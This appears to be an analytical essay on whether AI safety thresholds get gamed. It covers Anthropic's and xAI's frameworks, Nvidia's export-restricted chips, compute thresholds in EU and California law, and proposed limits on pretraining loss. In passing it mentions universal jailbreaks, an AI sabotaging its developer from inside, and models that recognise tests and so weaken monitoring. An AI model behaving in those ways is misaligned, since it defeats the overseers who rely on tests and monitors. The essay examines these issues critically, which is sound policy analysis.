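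The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach without setting the numbers itself. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. They may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The tiers don't have to be based on a single test score, and a company can still weigh several kinds of evidence when deciding whether a model has reached one.

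xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, and its June 2026 framework follows the code's language closely. But the public document does not state what the tiers are. In its August card, xAI says that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for biological and chemical knowledge. The model got 67.4% on the virology test, and a reader cannot tell whether the threshold is 68% or 95%. The code allows companies to publish a summary while giving regulators the full framework, so the EU's AI Office may know the answer. In August 2025, by contrast, anybody could compare 71.9% with 50%.

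## Are thresholds that rest on judgement harder to game than numbers?

A threshold that rests on judgement is harder to game by adjusting a test, because no single score decides the outcome. But it is easier to game by argument, especially when the developer is also the judge. The best-documented example is from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which it has since reworded four times. In February 2026 the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that a model had not reached the threshold. In November it told investors that it had now met the threshold.

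### The case for simple rules

The best-known defence of simple rules in banking is *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics, by running so as to keep its angle of gaze roughly constant. Haldane argued that bank regulators should also prefer simple rules. A large bank's capital requirement had come to depend on millions of calculations, and a bank that makes its own calculations has many chances to lower the requirement.

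Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 large banks on the eve of the 2008 crisis. They found that the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets regardless of their risk, distinguished the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the risk-adjusted ratios did. A bank can game the leverage ratio too, by swapping safe assets for risky ones of the same value, but not by changing a risk model.

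Haldane objected to complex rules, so his argument doesn't show whether numbers are better than judgement. He also wanted fewer, more experienced supervisors working from a shorter rulebook, which would give them more discretion. But those supervisors would be judging banks they don't run, whereas an AI developer usually judges itself.

If a threshold is vague, a developer can argue that its model is below it without falsifying or adjusting any test. Anyone could compare xAI's dishonesty scores with its limit, but if the threshold is the ability to automate a researcher's job, the developer can almost always name something that its model still does badly. However, judgement can also be stricter than a number, because the judge can consider a danger that no existing test measures.

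### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set some fairly definite rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It also promised to test its models every three months and to leave a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale.

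In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not fully kept to these rules. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. It would now make a case that its models were far enough from each threshold, rather than run prespecified tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the company's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

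Anthropic's decision to relax targets it had missed looks mostly like a justified correction, because the company disclosed the failures itself and AI tests do go out of date quickly. But relaxing missed targets invites suspicion, and the change left outsiders with less to check. Anyone who knows the dates can tell whether a test was late, but not whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

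The same revision added the AI research threshold. The table shows how its main wording changed.

| Date | What reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research, and AI that dramatically speeds up "effective scaling" |
| February 2026 | AI that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
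| April 2026 | The same doubling, defined as faster progress in AI's overall abilities and not as more productive researchers |
| July 2026 | Progress at twice both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further |

Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Doubling would mean two such years of progress in one, a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The July version has an alternative trigger, AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

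Anthropic said on its website that the April change clarified an ambiguity readers had noticed and did not significantly alter the policy. But the ambiguity mattered, because if doubling researchers' productivity had been enough, Anthropic would arguably have reached the threshold already. When it asked staff how much Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model in February, had raised their productivity, the median estimate was 100%, according to the model's system card as quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026).

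The company's reading is still more natural, since "two years of progress" refers to results. Research also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' speed does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The April change was probably an honest correction, but it shows how much a threshold can depend on a single phrase.

### A narrower security standard

In May 2025 Anthropic changed a required safeguard instead of a threshold. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, including protections against theft of the model. At first the security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. On May 14 Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It activated the ASL-3 protections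 the same month, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

Anthropic explained that the weapons danger came from many people gaining access to a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer forbidden requests in general, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated research, the danger was that an AI system would sabotage the company from inside, which can happen without theft.

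The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Even if few employees could steal a model, one who did and then published it could give everyone a copy without safeguards. Anthropic did not estimate this risk in its changelog.

Of Anthropic's revisions, this one fits the pattern of gaming best, because the company relaxed a requirement just before having to meet it. The timing resembles that of the London Whale model change. Investigators in that case established who had wanted the new model and why, but no comparable evidence has come out about who wanted Anthropic's change or why. Anthropic did publish the change, though it called it a "minor revision". Outsiders also can't tell whether the company would have met the stricter standard.

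### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic's tests of AI research ability could no longer rule out dangerous ability, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of them. The threshold in force, which dated from March 2025, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic based this decision primarily on a survey of 16 staff.

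The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

Five people initially chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and later reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

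Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. It was reasonable to ask them what they had meant, but if any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. The follow-up was therefore likely to lower the measured risk and very unlikely to raise it. METR had no reason to think that staff came under strong pressure to change their answers, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

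The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told participants at the start that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and a heading above the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could estimate such things accurately in any case, because its own experiments with programmers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. The productivity estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, which supports this doubt.

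METR's most serious objection was to the threshold itself. An AI system could speed up progress enormously by running every experiment and analysing the results, even if humans still chose the direction of research. Even an accurate survey about replacing researchers would have missed this danger, because the research would not be fully automated.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. If it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. METR was not fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but Anthropic removed nothing from it.

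Anthropic also gained little by deciding that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it was dealing with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own, and it published such a report anyway. Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". On this evidence, the survey was a poor measurement, biased in the company's favour, but probably not an attempt at gaming. A numerical limit would not obviously have worked better, because the tests that could have supplied the number were no longer informative.

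### How an index can reveal acceleration

To apply its newer threshold, Anthropic has to measure how fast AI is improving. A single benchmark is not enough, because models soon reach the top of it. A capabilities index solves this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. In the version created by the research group Epoch AI, the expected result of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

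$$\text{result}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where *C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's ability, *D*<sub>b</sub> the benchmark's difficulty and *a*<sub>b</sub> how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers find the values that best fit all the known results. Two models that both score 99% on an easy benchmark can therefore still get different index scores if one does better on a hard benchmark.

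Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. An analyst can plot the scores of successive models over time and compare the slope before and after a chosen date. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, progress became 1.9 times as fast.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found that ratio for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to produce the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From all the evidence, they judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

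The analyst has a lot of freedom in calculating the index. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 when it did the calculation in other ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A company that wanted a ratio below 2 could therefore find a defensible calculation that gave one.

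The index may also miss the models that matter most. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz discusses "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. It scored only 1.5 points higher on the AECI than Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, a gap equal to about a month's normal progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of diagnosing problems that had come up in Anthropic's own work, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not bothered to give Model 2 the general skills that count towards the index. If so, a developer could speed up its research with specialised models while its index score barely rose.

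Even a clear acceleration can be hard to explain. When an earlier model, Mythos Preview, scored well above the trend, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers rather than to AI, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*. It also estimated that the model made staff about four times as productive, but thought this was far too little to double the pace of progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration it saw in October, but was very unsure. Since July, Anthropic's threshold has required only that a large contribution from automation be plausible, so the company cannot cite this uncertainty alone as grounds for saying it has not crossed the threshold.

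### The July 2026 revision

On July 8, Anthropic changed the threshold to exclude a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose AI capabilities have been improving by 10 points a year and would slow to 5 without AI's help. If AI keeps the pace at 10, progress is twice what it would otherwise have been. This does not count under the July wording, because the pace would have to reach 20, twice the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models without significant AI help.

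Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. If AI only offsets a slowdown, progress may well continue at the same pace. This argument is coherent, but it ignores the danger that staff could lose track of research done mostly by AI, whether or not progress is accelerating.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included the new threshold and assessed the company's models as of July 15, one week after the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by that date, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

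On balance, the revision looks like an honest correction made at a bad time, and it probably did not change the result. It excluded cases where progress was steady or slowing, but METR's evidence suggested that Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Anthropic could settle this by applying both wordings to the same data. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose any change and the board must approve it, but this does not show who first raised the issue.

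The difference between what Anthropic reported publicly and privately is more worrying. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

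The public statement was consistent with the central estimate. But the estimate was so uncertain that the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing, and readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to 2. The numerical part of the threshold made this possible, because "less than 2" sounds like a clear result.

### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10 as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Eight days earlier, it had warned that it might "imminently" meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing the decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones. In the November 9 system card for its newest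 released model, Anthropic concluded, though with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold by itself.

The decision is good evidence against the view that developers always avoid crossing their own thresholds. Anthropic could easily have waited, because the estimates were spread around 2 and no released model had clearly met the threshold. Outsiders would have struggled to prove the company wrong, since it had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A strict numerical rule applied to the 1.97 would have left the threshold uncrossed, so in this case judgement was stricter than the number.

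But the company had other reasons to make the statement. It was planning a share offering of about $58 billion to $64 billion, and investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus. Some investors may also like that its AI is speeding up its research. And METR had published its findings five days earlier, which would have made silence harder to explain.

The consequences of crossing the threshold had also become less severe. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safety research fell too far behind, according to Semafor. An executive argued that a unilateral promise made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. Still,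 a developer should find it easier to admit crossing a threshold if it no longer has to pause.

Some obligations remain. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for dangerous behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and says an outside expert will review its risk reports. It promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic would usually judge for itself whether it had such a lead, and it says it cannot unilaterally commit to following the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

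Mowshowitz, writing about the August report, expected developers to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seemed harmless. He also expected them to act as though they had crossed one if a model was obviously dangerous but did not technically qualify. The November decision does not fit either prediction neatly, because Anthropic acknowledged the crossing but had already made the consequences less strict.

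Outsiders can't check the decision itself. As Zinner notes, Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also did not allow METR to publish some of the evidence, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

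## Do companies design around numbers written into law?

Chip makers design around numbers written into law, and they do it openly and within weeks. After the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia began offering a version of a restricted chip that was clearly slower on only one of the measures in the rule. There is much less evidence that AI developers keep their models under the compute thresholds in European and American law. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are below California's threshold, but more efficient training explains that at least as well as avoidance does.

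A company can't reword a law the way xAI and Anthropic reworded their own frameworks. It can lobby lawmakers, but if that fails, it has to change its product or accept the duties the law imposes.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia said in a filing that the requirement covered any chip roughly equal to the A100 and that it put about $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk. The Commerce Department published a general rule on October 7.

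The rule restricted a chip only if it reached limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed. Processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800, and the A100 scores 4,992 because it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second (312 × 16). Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), exactly the A100's speed.

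Nvidia responded with the A800, which had an interconnect speed of 400 GB/s. Its other main specifications were the same or nearly the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Chinese sellers were advertising the chip by early November, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Nvidia then slowed the H100's connections in the same way to make the H800. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* put the new speed at around 300 GB/s, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used the chips, later gave it as 400 GB/s.

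The table shows approximate figures for these chips and for the H20, which came later.

| Chip | Processing performance | Interconnect speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |

The H800 had more than three times the permitted processing performance, but it was legal because its connections were slow enough.

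A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap by replacing the old limits with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The agency had consulted its technical advisory committees at length. Export Compliance Daily quoted it as saying that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The new rule dropped interconnect speed and restricted any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more, which covered both the A800 and the H800.

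The rule also introduced performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that the density measure was meant to stop companies from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. A second, lower tier covered chips with processing performance of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6, or processing performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2.

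Nvidia then built the H20. Its processing performance is 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 limit, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 limit. But its memory is faster than the H100's, because the rule set no limit on memory speed.

In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and orders that it could no longer use. The government began granting licences again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has about the same processing performance as the H100, in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China*, Nvidia expects no revenue from China even though the H200 is approved for sale.

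### Did the chip rules work?

A company is hard to blame for building the best product that a published limit allows. Nvidia sold the A800 openly and broke no rule by doing so. A spokesperson said the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so it presumably expected Nvidia to keep selling weaker chips.

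The 2022 rule still largely failed to keep China from training advanced AI, and the agency came close to admitting this when it explained why it was replacing the rule. In 2024, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American models of the time. The slower connections did make the chips somewhat less convenient. AleksandarK reported in *NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100* that the A800 reached about 70% of the A100's performance, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to reduce the traffic between chips. But the rule had aimed to deny China such chips.

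The 2023 rule did better, since the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's processing performance and is poorly suited to most training. But it runs finished models well, because that depends heavily on memory speed. Running models has also become part of training them, because in reinforcement learning a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. The H20 was therefore more useful for advanced AI than one would expect from its processing performance.

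In both cases Nvidia took the first route around a limit, reducing performance on what the rule measured and keeping or improving the rest. A trader who sells far-out-of-the-money puts does something similar, though a risk manager may not notice the puts. The A800's specifications were public, but regulators still took a year to respond.

### What the compute thresholds trigger

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, so a developer can argue that its model poses none, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

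California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer of a model above it must publish a report when releasing the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer's annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework. Lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They raised the revenue requirement from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. California therefore has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a smaller model.

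New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, also used 10<sup>26</sup> operations but added a minimum training cost of $100 million. It covered some smaller models too, if their developers had trained them to imitate a model above the threshold, a technique called distillation. Lawmakers later brought the act closer to California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too.

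These duties mostly require disclosure. The California law is mainly meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). A large developer that already publishes safety reports would gain little by staying under the threshold, whereas Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. The incentive would be stronger for a company that publishes little, or if a later law required licences or audits at the same threshold.

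### How to count operations

For most language models, a good approximation of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) that the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 covers two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

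$$C \approx 6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (14.8\times10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$$

An analyst can check this figure against the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. At the H800's top speed for 16-bit operations, the chips would have performed about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time. The two figures agree if the chips averaged a third of their top speed, which is realistic. V3's training compute was therefore about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

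Deciding which computing to count is harder. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The European act also counts computing used to generate artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a large model that it never releases, then 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train a small one on the large one's answers. The small model exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> only if the rule assigns it enough of the large model's compute. Neither law counts the computing a model uses to answer customers' questions, although a model that works on a problem for longer often gives better answers.

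Developers could use each of these gaps to keep the count low. But they also distil models and use more computing power to answer each query because these methods produce cheap and capable products, so their use alone is not evidence of gaming.

### Looking for models just below the line

Economists who study taxes have a standard way to look for avoidance. If a tax rises sharply at an income of $50,000, and some people can adjust their income, too many will report slightly less than $50,000 and too few slightly more. The economist sorts incomes into narrow bands, fits a smooth curve to the bands far from the limit, and uses it to predict how many people each band near the limit would contain if nobody had adjusted. If band *j* contains *n*<sub>j</sub> people and the curve predicts *n̂*<sub>j</sub>, then

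$$\text{excess below} = \sum_{\text{just below}} (n_j-\hat n_j), \qquad \text{shortfall above} = \sum_{\text{just above}} (\hat n_j-n_j)$$

A bunching test compares the number of cases just above and just below a threshold with the numbers expected if the threshold didn't exist. If there is a large excess on one side and a large shortfall on the other, people are probably moving across the threshold. The test works well with millions of tax returns.

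This method works badly for AI models because there are so few of them. If the curve predicts four models between 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations and there are actually seven, the excess could easily be chance, which would produce seven or more about 11% of the time. If the curve predicted 400 models and there were 700, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

Outsiders also have to estimate training compute from prices, hardware and performance, because leading developers rarely publish it. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In December 2026 he explained how the true figure could be a quarter of that. An error of this size would move a model from well above California's threshold to just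 below it, which is enough to make bunching appear where there is none or to hide real bunching.

The limited data available does not suggest that developers avoid the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated that more than 30 models had exceeded it. But the leading developers could hardly have stayed under it and remained competitive, so this is weak evidence of how they would treat a threshold that was easier to avoid.

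Even a proper bunching test, which looks for clustering just below a limit, would not have detected Nvidia's A800 chip, because the chip's interconnect speed was a third below the limit. The convincing evidence was Nvidia's own account of why it made the chip. For AI models, the equivalent would be training plans from before and after a law passed.

### Most Claude models are under 10<sup>26</sup>

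On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Kaplan added that these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, so they cover the same main stages as California's definition.

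A model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is not a "frontier model" under California law, however capable it is. The law still applies to Anthropic if any of its models is above the threshold. Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

Efficiency explains the disclosure at least as well as avoidance does. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and computing power is expensive and scarce, so a developer would want to use less of it even if no law existed. Many of the models also used "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup>, whereas a company held back by the threshold would normally use nearly all the compute it allowed. This last argument is not conclusive, because Nvidia's A800 also stayed well below the limit it was designed around. But Nvidia gave up speed that its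 customers wanted, and there is no sign that Anthropic gave up anything.

Anthropic also had little to gain, since it publishes a safety framework and a system card for its main models anyway. And a company deliberately staying under a legal threshold would have had good reason not to announce it.

### A number that someone games and a number that goes out of date

A threshold can lose its meaning because companies respond to it or because the world changes around it. The test is whether the company would have done the same thing if the law had contained no number. Nvidia had no other reason to slow down the A100's connections, whereas Anthropic had strong reasons to train its models more efficiently regardless of the law. The 2022 chip limit was therefore gamed, though lawfully, in the sense used for trading limits, while the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold appears to be going out of date. Going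 out of date is closer to Goodhart's original observation about monetary targets.

A compute threshold can go out of date quickly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, the compute needed for a given level of ability after *t* years is

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{3^{t}}$$

An ability that first required 10<sup>26</sup> operations would require about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two. A little later, the number of operations required would fall below the European threshold too.

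The same number can also become too strict, because as computing gets cheaper, small companies cross it with models that are no longer remarkable. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made this objection to a proposed American threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said leading models are associated with about 100 times as many, or 10<sup>27</sup>. Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggests that most Claude models fall far below 10<sup>27</sup>. But his objection and the opposite one can both be right, because a compute threshold may cover a mediocre model that was trained wastefully and still miss a dangerous one that was trained efficiently.

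The two failures need different repairs. If companies are gaming a measure, regulators need one that is harder to game, as the Bureau of Industry and Security sought when it dropped interconnect speed as a criterion. If the measure is out of date, someone needs the power to revise it. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. California's legislature kept that power for itself. It acknowledged in the text of the law (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

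Other proposals rely less on compute. A ballot measure that California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January would let a new commission define a capability threshold. In November the state recommended baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects better algorithms as well as more compute.

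An out-of-date threshold can also become easier to game. When a leading model needed several times 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer had to sell a worse product to stay below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. If it can now build a leading model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, it can stay below the threshold while giving up almost nothing, and might do so just to reduce its paperwork or legal risk slightly.

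## Would a shared limit on pretraining loss be gamed?

Developers could easily game such a limit, because small changes can worsen a model's pretraining loss and leave its abilities almost intact. Auditors with access to the training code would probably catch the crude versions. A bigger weakness, even without cheating, is that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of later training, which has produced much of AI's recent progress.

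No developer has adopted a limit of this kind, so there is no record of how companies behave under one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the shared limit on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published a reply on December 4.

### How to calculate pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model reads a vast amount of text and learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. To measure how well it has learned, testers show it text that it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and records the probability that it gives to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

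$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

A lower loss is better. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69; at 41%, it is about 0.90. Because of the logarithm, a confident mistake raises the loss sharply. A correct token that the model gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6 to the total before averaging, and one given a probability of one in a million adds 13.8.

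Loss has some advantages as a basis for limits. Models soon reach the top score on an ordinary benchmark, but they can keep getting better at predicting text for a long time. Loss also falls when algorithms improve, which a compute threshold misses. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### What Pachocki proposed

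Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that new abilities come mainly from progress in pretraining, and that developers should therefore track loss and base shared safety standards on it. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, while acknowledging that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of checking models to work less well by then, because models will be better at recognising tests. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person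 or program reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Better models have lower losses, so the limit would be a floor, and a developer evading it would have to report a higher loss than its model achieved. The window is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, and Pachocki did not propose it as the first limit. Three of his colleagues soon said that OpenAI was not making a specific proposal.

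How soon models might reach the window depends heavily on which years an analyst extrapolates from. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the first rate and less than 14 months at the second.

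The second rate is uncertain because it comes from only a few models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve was produced by the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is short.

Pachocki conceded four weaknesses in his idea. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists these and adds others. Critics base their main objections on two of the four, the difficulty of comparing developers and the progress made outside pretraining.

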